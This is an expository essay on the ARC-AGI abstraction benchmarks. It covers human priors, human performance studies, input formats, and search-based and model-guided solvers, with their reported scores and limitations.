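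### A finite sample of an open-ended space

The space of possible tasks is open-ended, but every published test is finite. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in its private set. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of them public, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays them. A table of the right answers would get a perfect score on any finite set, and only the secrecy of the tasks stops someone from making one.

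A finite sample still provides some evidence about the tasks it leaves out. If a system solves 80 per cent of 120 tasks, we can use ordinary statistics to estimate that it would solve between about 73 and 87 per cent of tasks that the same people might have written in the same way. Nobody can calculate such a range for the whole space of tasks, because that would require knowing how likely each kind of task is, and Chollet left the space undefined.

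People who write puzzles also have habits, so their tasks cover some regions of the space heavily and leave others empty. Unlike a generator's habits, theirs aren't written in code, but a model can learn them from examples. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent more tasks of the same kind and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. The loop can produce millions of tasks, enough to cover the region around the test so densely that the model has little left to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether developers intended it or not.

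If so, the second premise held for individual tasks but not for the collection as a whole. A test task's rule could be absent from the training data even though the data contained thousands of similar tasks. Chollet's table of stored situations succeeds in the same way, although he had expected a lack of generated data to rule it out for ARC.

In 2019 Chollet suggested a way to keep producing new kinds of task. A "teacher" program would generate tasks for a "student" system and keep learning as the student improved, so that the tasks stayed new to the student but were ones it could solve. The teacher would draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, to avoid running out of new tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation continued to use human authors and set up its own small game studio.

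## Priors shared with humans and how they shorten a search

People who write puzzles for other people rely on shared assumptions, for instance that a block of red cells is one object. According to the third premise, a few such priors are enough to solve the tasks, and developers can build them into machines.

### Why a solver needs assumptions

According to the No Free Lunch theorem, any two algorithms for search or learning do equally well on average over all possible problems. To see why, suppose a puzzle's input is a row of two cells, each black or white, and its output is a single black or white cell. There are four possible inputs and therefore 2^4, or 16, possible rules. After a solver has seen the correct output for three of the inputs, two rules still fit. They disagree about the fourth input, so any answer is right under one rule and wrong under the other. Over all 16 rules, every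 method of answering, including tossing a coin, is right half the time on average.

Now suppose the solver assumes that the output always copies the same input cell. Only two rules are left, "copy the left cell" and "copy the right cell", and a single demonstration whose input has one black and one white cell shows which is correct.

Chollet concludes from the theorem that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. He attributes both people's ability to generalize and the limits of that ability to human priors. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest.

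Chollet thinks a fair test should list every prior it assumes and keep that list close to what humans are born with. Systems with richer priors should not take the test, and systems with fewer are at a disadvantage. In principle, if two systems reach the same skill from the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent. But Chollet thinks fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

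The theorem supports only part of this. It shows that a solver needs some assumption, but that could be a general preference for short programs, which assumes nothing about objects or numbers. Chollet justifies the choice of human priors with a separate argument, that we can meaningfully measure intelligence only over tasks relevant to humans.

### Core Knowledge and the four groups of priors

Chollet took his list from the theory of Core Knowledge, which *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler described four main systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and considered a fifth for social life. The object system includes the expectations that things hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, and affect each other only by contact. The action system treats some things as agents that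 pursue goals efficiently. The number system handles small quantities, and the space system handles distance, direction, and inside and outside.

ARC-AGI-1 adapts these systems to grids. The examples in the table come from Chollet's paper.

| Group | What a solver may assume | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | Cells that touch or share a colour can form one object, which persists despite noise or overlap and can affect others by contact | Move the red object towards the blue one until they touch |
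| Goal-directedness | The input and output may be the start and end of a purposeful process | Extend a line that turns at obstacles and reaches a goal efficiently |
| Numbers and counting | Objects can be counted, compared and sorted, in quantities up to about ten | Find the object that appears most often |
| Basic geometry and topology | Lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying and containment matter | Draw the symmetrical version of a shape around a marker |

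Chollet concedes that goal-directedness may not be strictly necessary, because the grids have no time dimension. It also seems to be the least common of the four priors. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) sorted 75 training tasks by the main prior involved and put 31 under geometry, 20 under objects, 15 under numbers and 9 under goals. When 40 people attempted these tasks, no category was significantly harder than another. Tasks were harder when their rules combined more notions or when those notions interacted more closely.

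### One rule in three languages

A prior helps a search because it provides a language in which the right rule is short. Here is a made-up version of the first task in the table, with 2 for red and 1 for blue:

```
input                output

. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
. 2 2 . . . 1 1      . . . . 2 2 1 1
. 2 2 . . . 1 1      . . . . 2 2 1 1
. . . . . . . .      . . . . . . . .
```

Suppose first that the solver's language only has cells. The crudest program repaints eight cells by their position, but it fails as soon as another demonstration has the objects somewhere else. A general program has to go through the grid, check whether red has reached blue, and otherwise shift every red cell one place to the right:

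```
repeat
    go through the rows from top to bottom
        go through the columns from left to right
            if this cell is red
                if the cell to its right is blue
                    stop
    go through the columns from right to left
        go through the rows from top to bottom
            if this cell is red
                paint this cell black
                paint the cell to its right red
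```

The second pass runs from right to left so that it doesn't shift the same red cell twice.

This language needs only 16 instructions: "repeat", "stop", four ways of going through the rows or columns, five tests and five paint commands. There is one test and one paint command for the current cell and for each of its four neighbours, and each takes one of ten colours. A line can therefore take 6 + 10 × 10 = 106 forms, so there are 106^11 programs of eleven lines, not counting different indentations.

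In a language with objects, the same rule takes two lines:

```
repeat until the red object touches the blue object
    move the red object one cell towards the blue object
```

Suppose this language has 150 primitives, each taking two colours. A line then has 15,000 possible forms, far more than in the cell language, but the program is so much shorter that the search is still far smaller. If the language also has a primitive for sliding one object towards another until they touch, the program needs only one line.

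| Language | Lines | Description length | Candidates | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 11 | 74 bits | 1.9 × 10^22 | 600 million years |
| Objects | 2 | 28 bits | 2.3 × 10^8 | 4 minutes |
| Objects, with "slide until touching" | 1 | 14 bits | 15,000 | 0.015 seconds |

The cell program also works in only one direction. If the blue object can be to the left, above or below, the program needs more code for each case, while the object programs don't change.

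A programmer wrote the instructions for finding an object and checking for contact once, as part of the language, so the search never has to discover them. The same notions shorten the rules of many other tasks. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) argues that ARC tasks are not suited to search because objects can have any shape and colour and stand in many relations to one another. The variety of shapes is less of an obstacle than this suggests, since a program that moves "the red object" works for any shape. The variety of relations is a more serious obstacle because the language needs a way to express each one.

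A solver also has to divide the grid into the right objects. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced simpler grid puzzles organised by concept, points out that recognising an object can depend on context. Two green blocks that meet only at a corner may be one object in one task and two in another. Favole and colleagues' solver therefore searches for a way to divide the grid and a program at the same time. In a real task that resembles the made-up one, coloured dots move towards a grey bar until they touch it and then turn grey. The solver treated the bar as the largest object and needed only two rules, one to slide everything else towards it and one to recolour.

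### What people can do with the tasks

If the premise is right, people should be able to solve the tasks without training. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Fast and flexible* with 95 people recruited online. Each person got 10 tasks, chosen at random from 40 training tasks with fairly small outputs, and had three attempts at each. Average accuracy was 83.8 per cent, although only 38.1 per cent of people solved the hardest task. The program that won the 2020 competition solved 57.5 per cent of the same 40 tasks.

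The mistakes suggest that people were thinking in terms of objects. In one task, the solver must line up a red and a yellow object with a blue one. People who got it wrong usually kept the right shapes and colours, and aligned the objects correctly in one direction. The program's wrong answers stretched the shapes, and one shape seemed to wrap around from one edge of the grid to the other. Johnson and colleagues found this difference hard to measure, so they compared the answers mainly by eye.

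People also described each rule in words, mentioning colours most often, followed by objects and geometry. Tasks with longer descriptions tended to be harder, with a correlation of −0.50 between description length and accuracy. Similarly, rules that are long in a DSL are hard for an enumerator to find. The correlation in people doesn't prove that length causes the difficulty, since they may write more about a rule they find confusing.

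*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to all 800 public tasks, with 1,729 participants. Most people were given five tasks, so about ten to twelve people attempted each one. Average accuracy within three attempts was 76.2 per cent on the training set and 64.2 per cent on the harder evaluation set. With two attempts, the current limit, the figures were 72.6 and 60.2 per cent. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation study left some tasks unfinished. LeGris and colleagues put the three-attempt average for that set between 55.9 and 68.9 per cent, depending on how those people would have done on the tasks they didn't finish.

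Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person, which is good evidence that nearly all of them are within human reach, but not that a typical person can solve nearly all of them. On the evaluation set, a third of participants solved every task they tried, but a sixth solved none. LeGris and colleagues warn that their averages describe internet workers paid at a particular rate, not human ability in general.

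Practice within a session doesn't seem to help much. Chollet predicted this in 2019 but said it needed testing. In their larger experiment, Ahn and colleagues gave 220 people up to 75 tasks over two hours, in random order and with three attempts at each. Average accuracy was 80.1 per cent. People began drawing sooner as the session went on, but became slightly less accurate. Fatigue may have hidden some learning, and the researchers had chosen tasks with little overlap, so people had less they could apply from one task to the next.

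Shared priors can also lead people to the same wrong answer. In one pattern-completion task, 54 people in the larger experiment were right the first time, but three wrong answers were together more common. Ahn and colleagues attribute such errors to common inductive biases, which are tendencies in how people generalize from a few examples. These biases help people learn quickly by excluding most possible rules, but they sometimes exclude the intended one.

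None of these studies shows that the four groups of priors are enough, because adults also use everything else they have learned. Young children provide a better test. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes KidsARC, a set of 17 small puzzles designed to study how children approach such tasks. Each puzzle has only one demonstration, so the solver depends even more on its priors.

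The main study in *KiVA* (2024) tested 42 children aged three to five on visual analogies involving simple transformations. Another ten children tried a version for adults, and none did better than chance. This second group was small and the puzzles were not ARC tasks, so the result is not conclusive, but it fits the view that solving harder puzzles takes more than the concepts a small child already has.

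### Are these priors innate, and are they all that people use?

Chollet acknowledges that the exact nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem, and that ARC may not capture it correctly. Favole and colleagues note that later work expanded the theory from four main systems to six.

Whether a notion is innate hardly matters for comparing machines with adults. If every child learns by age four that objects persist, test designers can still assume that knowledge, and programmers can still build it into a solver. The priors only have to be ones that nearly all people share and that developers can give to machines. Chollet used innateness to keep the list of priors short and free of cultural knowledge.

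The short list of core priors may leave out much of what people use. Adults have years of experience with vision, puzzles and games. Some of Johnson and colleagues' participants described shapes as Tetris pieces, flowers or vessels, and a few called a cell next to a box its "tail". The researchers suggest that such concepts may contribute to people's speed and flexibility, in addition to the core priors. Chollet designed the tasks so that nobody would need acquired knowledge, but people can still use it.

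This makes it hard to apply Chollet's rule that systems with richer priors should not take the test. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text, and arguably adult humans. Nobody applies it strictly, and AI companies routinely report their models' ARC-AGI scores. Since nobody can fully measure prior knowledge, it would be hard to say which systems to exclude.

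A weaker version of the premise, that the tasks don't require specialised knowledge, still holds. A developer therefore can't blame a low score on facts the system was never taught. However, a high score doesn't show that the system used only the priors on the list.

### Grids as text and grids as images

People see an ARC-AGI task as a picture, but most language models receive it as rows of digits. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell's right-hand neighbour is the next digit in the text, while the cell below it is 30 digits further on. The model has to reconstruct a vertical line from the positions of its digits, while a person sees it at once. A model might fail because it lacks a visual prior that sighted people have, even if its reasoning is sound.

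Showing the model a picture, the obvious remedy, has mostly lowered scores so far. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) tested five input formats with GPT-4o on 100 ARC tasks, and text alone worked best. On *ARCANA* (2026), a newer benchmark of abstraction and analogy, adding images to the text lowered most models' scores but helped with some concepts, such as clocks and pendulums.

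In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on ConceptARC tasks presented as text and as images. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1 per cent right from text and 5.6 per cent from images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0 to 4.2 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2 to 5.2 per cent. People, who worked from images, got 73 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture. When o3 could run Python code, which let it use image-processing software, its score on images rose to 29.2 per cent.

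These models date from 2025 and stronger ones now exist, but the study also shows why the format matters when a model succeeds. Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as well as the answer, and checked whether the rule used the concept the puzzle's designers intended. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Given the puzzle as text, Gemini produced a rule that sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but it depends on the arbitrary digits that stand for the colours, which a person looking at the picture never sees.

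When o3 had text input and access to Python, about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers couldn't classify roughly 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers. People mentioned objects more often in their rules, while the models more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

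When given images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0 per cent of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29.2 per cent. Its score on images therefore understated how often it had found the rule, while its score on text overstated it. Comparisons between a person's score and a model's are hard to interpret when the two get the same puzzle in such different forms.

### A language that already contains the answers

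The language in the last row of the table includes "slide until touching" as a primitive, which leaves the solver almost nothing to find, so most of the credit may belong to whoever added it. Yet Chollet's sketch of a solver also has Core Knowledge built into its DSL. His list includes contact between objects, which he illustrates with a red object that moves until it touches a blue one. Whether "slide until touching" is a prior or a stored solution is therefore a matter of degree.

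One test of a new primitive is whether it helps with tasks its designer was not trying to solve. Favole and colleagues used ConceptARC to find out what their language lacked, then added operations until the language covered nearly all of the benchmark. This raised their ConceptARC score from 36.9 to 99.4 per cent, which they say is not surprising because they had designed the additions for that benchmark.

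Adding the new operations raised the number of solved tasks on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 from 73 to 110 out of 400, so they captured notions that recur outside ConceptARC. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the solver got 3 out of 120 tasks both with and without them. Favole and colleagues suspect that those tasks need more elaborate combinations of operations, which a longer list of primitives does not provide.

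## What search without a trained model has solved

In 2019, Chollet expected a public contest to quickly expose any shortcuts in his benchmark. The first contest ran for three months on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and ended in May 2020. Entrants submitted programs, which Kaggle ran on 100 hidden tasks. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, an account by one of the entrants, reports that the organisers were confident nobody would solve even 20 of them. The winning program solved about 20 and contained no neural network. No entry that relied on deep learning scored above 1 per cent.

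### The winning program of 2020

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won with a search program in C++. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe how it works. Its language has 42 functions, each of which turns one grid into another. Some functions need a setting, such as which of the ten colours to erase, and counting every setting separately gives 142 variants. The program handles a task in six steps:

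1. It converts the task's colours to a standard form and guesses the size of the output grid.
2. It puts the demonstration inputs and the test input together in one set, called a piece, and applies every variant to the whole piece. It then applies every variant to the results, and so on, in chains of up to four steps.
3. It merges any new piece that is identical to an old one.
4. It compares each piece with the demonstration outputs. If they match, the piece already contains an answer for the test input.
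5. If no piece matches, it tries to build the output by laying several pieces on top of one another.
6. It ranks the solutions by a measure of complexity and submits the best three, the limit at the time.

The 142 variants can form about 400 million four-step chains. The search produces at most 10 million different pieces, about one for every forty chains. Because each piece includes the test grid, merging can't discard a program that differs from another only on the test.

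The fifth step goes beyond four-function chains. Suppose each output shows a shape with a blue outline and a red filling, and one piece contains the outline and another the filling. Testing every pair of 10 million pieces would take more than three years at a million pairs a second. Wind's program instead picks a piece that matches as much of the output as possible, then looks for another that matches the remaining cells. This is fast, but it can miss a good combination if neither piece looks promising by itself.

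This program combines brute-force search with search guided by hand-written rules. It tries every chain of up to four functions, and writers on ARC-AGI usually cite it as the classic case of brute force. But its overlay step uses the demonstration outputs to decide which pieces to try.

### How much of the score came from the programmer

Wind developed the language by solving tasks by hand, as Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022) note in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee say that Wind used 100 tasks from the evaluation set, the harder of the two public sets, and suspect that this helps explain the program's unusually good results there. When they ran the program on the public tasks, it solved 209 of the 400 training tasks and 160 of the 400 evaluation tasks (40 per cent). On the hidden set, it solved only 20.6 per cent.

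If the program solved all 100 of the tasks that Wind had worked through, it solved 60 of the other 300, or 20 per cent, which is close to its score on the hidden tasks. In that case, a language fitted to known tasks could easily account for the whole gap. But nobody has reported separate results for the 100 and the 300, and the hidden tasks may be harder.

The Weights & Biases account describes its author's own program, which also searched a DSL, using simple rules to drop unpromising branches. The program solved 20 training tasks but only one hidden task. Both entrants used search, so most of the difference must come from Wind's choice of functions, the overlay step and the speed of the code. The leading entrants independently arrived at much the same operations: cutting out parts of a grid, recolouring them, checking symmetries, and moving or copying objects.

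All 100 hidden tasks also counted toward the public leaderboard, so as the contest went on, entrants could use their scores to tune their programs to tasks they had never seen. Even someone not trying to do this would tend to drop a routine that failed to raise the score. *Formal Fields* (2020) points out that almost a thousand participants could submit three times a day for three months, and concludes that the tasks were no longer really unseen by the end.

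*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes Wind, the winner, as doubting that the solution brought artificial general intelligence any closer.

### Nearly half the tasks, but not by one program

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams using variations of brute-force program search solved 49 per cent of the hidden tasks between them in the 2020 contest. It concludes that basic brute-force search could technically have scored 49 per cent that year.

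That conclusion goes too far, because no single program solved 49 per cent of the tasks. A program that combined all the entries would have had to choose three answers for each task. If one entry found the right grid and hundreds of others produced different wrong ones, the task counts toward the 49 per cent, but the combined program would still need to recognise the right grid. Voting would not help, since an answer that only one entry found would lose to any wrong answer that several entries shared. The combined program would also have needed far more computing time than the rules allowed, because each entry could use the whole allowance.

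Counting a task as solved if any entry solved it also rewards luck. If a hundred people guess their way through a multiple-choice test, almost every question will be answered correctly by at least one of them. The effect is weaker in ARC-AGI because guessing a whole grid is much harder, but entries tuned to the leaderboard had many chances to solve an extra task by luck.

Smaller combinations give a better idea of what one program could have done. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* reports that the top two programs of 2020 did better together than either did alone. The best single entry of this type reached 40 per cent on the same hidden tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues. Its author, Agnis Liukis, finished joint second on score among the 2024 prize winners, when Kaggle entries could use only about $10 worth of computing. One program eventually came within nine percentage points of 49 per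 cent, but only after four years in which other people improved their languages and the same hidden tasks stayed in use.

The combined figure, however, is more relevant for judging the benchmark, because it shows how many tasks this kind of search could solve. ARC-AGI-2 therefore excludes tasks that the 2020 programs had solved.

### Better languages and the second benchmark

Researchers later tried to get more from search by changing the language the programs were written in. Xu and colleagues turned each grid into a graph of objects and the relations between them. Their solver, ARGA, uses the demonstrations to derive constraints that rule out some programs, and avoids operations that have recently worked badly. ARGA solved 57 of 160 tasks about objects. Its language was built for objects and is of little use on other tasks, and when Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran it on the full public sets,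 it solved only 49 of the 400 training tasks and 10 of the 400 evaluation tasks.

A solver can also add operations to its own language. Alford and colleagues gave a search program five operations and 36 tasks about symmetry. It solved 16 by enumeration, turned fragments that recurred in its solutions into new operations, and searched again. After several rounds, it solved 22 tasks with the same time per round. One of the new solutions mirrors a grid in four directions, and its program was too long to find using only the original operations. No neural network guided the search, but the researchers had picked tasks with a lot of shared structure.

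These gains did not carry over to ARC-AGI-2. In 2025, Chollet and colleagues tested Wind's program on the semi-private sets of both versions. It scored 17.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, or about two tasks out of 120. They treat scores below 5 per cent on the newer test as noise. The drop was partly due to the designers selecting tasks to resist this kind of program, but it also shows that the selection worked on tasks nobody had tried the program on. In 2026, two new solvers without neural networks were tested on ARC-AGI-2, with quite different results.

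### AlexNot

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger investigate how far a solver can get without deep learning. Their solver, AlexNot, searches for the program that best compresses the demonstrations, evaluating each candidate by its complexity and the number of mistakes it makes.

A made-up example shows why a search should count both a program's length and the corrections its output needs. A 10-by-10 output grid takes about 332 bits to store cell by cell. Suppose a 30-bit program gets 97 of the 100 cells right. Each correction takes about 10 bits to specify the cell's position and colour, so the program and its three corrections take 60 bits. A 45-bit program that gets every cell right is a better explanation because it needs no corrections. But the first program is already far shorter than the stored grid, even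 with its corrections, so a search that scores candidates by total bits can use it as a sign of progress. A search that accepts only exact fits would discard it.

AlexNot uses this signal in an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate programs, varies them and favours the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers, which look for the kinds of notion Core Knowledge covers, guide the search towards promising programs. Case and Danger compare the matchers' role to that of human intuition. The search also keeps many explanations instead of one and estimates how likely each answer is, much as Solomonoff's method weighs every program that fits.

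AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a score of 13.33 per cent. It used about 30 seconds of processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three private scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The difference in cost is striking, but the score comparison is generous. Chollet and colleagues report that those three entries scored 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent, so AlexNot matches only the third. The 2025 entries also faced secret tasks, whereas anyone writing pattern-matchers can study the public ones. With only 120 tasks, AlexNot's score is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 21 per cent.

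Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. AlexNot runs through the contest's 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on Kaggle's hardware, which leaves almost all of the 12-hour limit for NVARC. Together they scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard, on tasks that Case and Danger could not see. NVARC's 24.0 per cent comes from the private set, while the leaderboard uses the semi-private one, so the difference between the two scores is not a reliable measure of AlexNot's contribution.

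AlexNot is only partly a brute-force program. It tests many candidates, but not in a fixed order, and it has too little time to test them all. Even at a million programs a second, 30 seconds would cover only 6 per cent of the four-step chains in a language of 150 primitives. Its results therefore don't show that blind search solves ARC-AGI-2, only that a system can solve some of the tasks with very little computing and no training data, as long as people have supplied good heuristics.

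Case and Danger argue that AlexNot displays "non-trivial fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. Some of that efficiency comes from the people who wrote the pattern-matchers, which again raises Chollet's question about whose intelligence a score measures. But the general method also works beyond grids. Case and Danger used a variant to recover known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, which would be hard to explain if the method relied entirely on tricks for ARC-AGI.

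### An evolutionary solver with more time

In November 2026, Favole and colleagues published FairlySymbolic, a solver that searches for objects and rules at the same time. It starts by listing simple programs, adds random ones, and keeps a population of 40. Each program has at most five rules, and each rule selects some objects and acts on them, such as by moving or recolouring them. There are 55 types of action.

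Like AlexNot, FairlySymbolic gives programs partial credit. It compares the objects in a program's output with those in the correct grid by number, colour, shape and position, and counts the wrong cells. It then keeps the better programs, mixes and alters them, and makes small adjustments to the best. Once a program fits every demonstration, the solver uses its remaining time to look for a shorter one.

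Favole and colleagues weakened the search in stages to measure how much this guidance helped. All versions used the same language and had two minutes per task on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The full version solved 184. Giving credit only for demonstrations that were completely right reduced this to 153. Generating programs at random, without evolution, reduced it to 107, and also removing the final adjustments left 92. The full version thus needed feedback from the task for about half of its solutions. Random programs in a well-chosen language were enough for the rest, which supports the view that many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have short rules.

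An earlier evolutionary entry shows how much the rest of the design matters. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* reports that, in the 2020 contest, a program that evolved chains of grid operations solved 3 per cent of the hidden tasks and 7.68 per cent of the training tasks.

FairlySymbolic solved only 3 of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with up to 64 minutes for each, while AlexNot solved 16 in half a minute each. Both solvers evolve programs, reward simplicity and draw on Core Knowledge, so the difference must come from their languages, their heuristics or the way they score candidates. Nobody has swapped these parts between the two solvers to find out which matters most.

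### Which tasks fall and which resist

Favole and colleagues also counted the rules in each program that fitted the demonstrations of an ARC-AGI-1 training task, and checked whether the program also solved the test. A program without rules applies a single operation, such as a rotation, to the whole grid. The counts combine three runs, so the same task can appear more than once.

| Rules in the program | Programs that fit | Share that also solve the test |
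|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% |
| 1 | 296 | 95% |
| 2 | 103 | 77% |
| 3 | 80 | 64% |
| 4 or more | 62 | 47% |

More than 60 per cent of the successful fits needed at most one rule. Longer programs were rarer, as expected given the growth in the number of candidates. They were also less reliable, and fits with four or more rules were wrong on the test more often than not. Favole and colleagues suggest this may be because harder tasks need longer explanations and because a larger space of programs contains more that fit by accident.

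One task shows how a program can fit the demonstrations by accident. The solver found a program that reproduced all four demonstrations by extending lines from single cells towards other objects until something blocked them. The test grid contained extra cells that happened to be aligned with these lines, and the program wrongly joined them. None of the demonstrations covered that situation.

More search time often produces more programs that fit a task's examples without solving the task. When Favole and colleagues raised the limit from 14 to 64 minutes per task, the number of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with a fitting program rose by 18, but the number solved rose by only 7. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, the number with a fitting program rose from 7 to 10, and the number solved stayed at 3. A faster computer alone would therefore not be enough, at least with this language.

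Some rules require long programs in almost any language a person would think to design. *NSA* (2025) notes that hand-written programs exist for all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but the most complex need up to 60 elementary steps. A language with 150 primitives has about 4 × 10^130 possible chains of that length. The hand-written programs therefore prove that the language can express the rules, but not that a search could find them.

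In other cases, one missing primitive turns a short rule into a long program. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe a language with no operation for finding the edge of an object. To find the edge, a program had to draw a border around the object, draw another around that border, and keep only the part that overlapped with the original grid. A search can still find a program that needs one or two such workarounds, but not one that needs them in every part.

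Adding a primitive for every such case is a poor solution, because some operations rarely recur. For example, one task in the Weights & Biases account puts orange cells above, below and beside each blue cell, and yellow cells diagonally next to each red one. A person can make up these operations on the spot, but few programmers would think to include them in a general language for grids.

When a program fails to solve a task, it is often hard to tell whether its language can't express a solution or its search didn't find one. In 55 runs with various settings, an earlier version of FairlySymbolic solved 86 of the 400 training tasks every time, 122 some of the time and 192 never. The language can express solutions to the 122 tasks solved only sometimes, since at least one run solved each of them, so the failures in other runs came from the search. For the 192, as Favole and colleagues point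 out, no one can attribute the failures to the language without first checking whether it can express the intended solution.

They did find a clear gap in one task, where markers inside a grey area of the grid show which colour each object should become, like the legend of a map. The solver found a sequence of recolouring steps that fitted both demonstrations, but it had no direct way to read the legend and apply it to a new grid. No fixed primitive can encode what these markers mean, because each grid defines their meaning anew. Chollet and colleagues used symbols of this kind in many of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

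## Search guided by trained models

A trained model can propose different programs for different tasks, including ones no programmer planned for. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34 per cent before the 2024 contest. An OpenAI system reached 87.5 per cent by the end of that year, and the best systems had passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026.

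Most of these systems work in a loop. The model reads the demonstrations and proposes a candidate program, the system checks it against the demonstrations, and the model revises it. Suppose the hidden rule is "keep the largest object and paint it red", and the model first proposes a program that only keeps the largest object. The check shows the right shape in the wrong colour every time, so the model adds a step that paints it red. An enumerator would drop the first program and try the next one on its list, even if the two were unrelated.

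### Thousands of programs for each task

Greenblatt's 2024 system is a simple example. GPT-4o wrote Python programs and revised them by trial and error, and the system took its answers from the programs that reproduced every demonstration. *Solution Summary*, by the contestant ironbar, quotes Greenblatt's own figures of around 8,000 programs per task and 50 per cent accuracy on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1.

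With 8,000 tries in a language of 150 primitives, an enumerator would finish only the one-step chains and about a third of the two-step chains. GPT-4o could start with candidates that were far more likely to be right because it had been trained on human-written code.

The method works only as well as the model that proposes the programs. ARC Prize (2025) describes SOAR, a system that trains an open language model on records of its own searches to improve its later proposals. SOAR solved up to 52 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports on three months of experiments that included extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and ended with a score of 1.67 per cent, or two tasks out of 120. Software can test a program on an ARC-AGI-2 task as easily as on an ARC-AGI-1 task, so the most likely explanation is that the model hardly ever proposed a correct program.

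Probability explains why more samples bring diminishing gains. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a task once in a thousand tries. With 1,000 samples, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and with 3,000 samples a 95 per cent chance. Beyond that, more samples mainly help with tasks where correct programs are rarer. If as many tasks need 100 to 1,000 samples as need 1,000 to 10,000, and so on, each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of solved tasks.

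This pattern can arise with any model that draws independent samples, even one that needs very few, although Knoop and Chollet take it to be the mark of brute force. The pattern also implies that a better model can replace a lot of computing. A new model that writes correct programs ten times as often solves about as many extra tasks as a tenfold increase in samples would, with no extra computing per task.

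### Training again on the task itself

Another approach skips programs and has the model write the output grid directly. The difficulty is that a general model may never have met the rule. Test-time training addresses this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on the demonstrations of the task it is about to solve. A typical system works as follows:

1. Before the contest, a team trains a language model on a large collection of puzzles, with the grids written out as text.
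2. For each test task, software turns the demonstrations into exercises by hiding one output and asking the model to predict it from the other pairs.
3. The software makes more exercises by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids.
4. The model trains on these exercises for a few minutes at most.
5. The model answers several rotated or recoloured versions of the test. The software reverses the changes and submits the grids that come up most often or that the model rates as most likely.

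Three demonstrations give three exercises. Each exercise has eight rotated or mirrored versions, and the nine colours other than black can be swapped in 362,880 ways, which makes about 8.7 million variants. A system uses only a small sample of them.

The model can't check a finished grid against the demonstrations, so the method instead relies on agreement between its answers to different versions of the test. ironbar argues for combining this method with program writing, because software can verify a program and use its errors to improve it.

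The team that won the 2024 contest, the ARChitects, also searched through possible grids. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) explain in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that the team's software followed every way of writing the grid whose probability stayed above a cut-off, then ranked the results by how likely the model found them in several symmetrical views. If the cut-off were 10 per cent, at most ten grids could survive, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100 per cent. Blind enumeration of a 10-by-10 grid has 10^100 candidates. However, the smaller search succeeds only if the model gives the right grid a probability above the cut-off.

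The ARChitects scored 53.5 per cent on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5 per cent but was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code.

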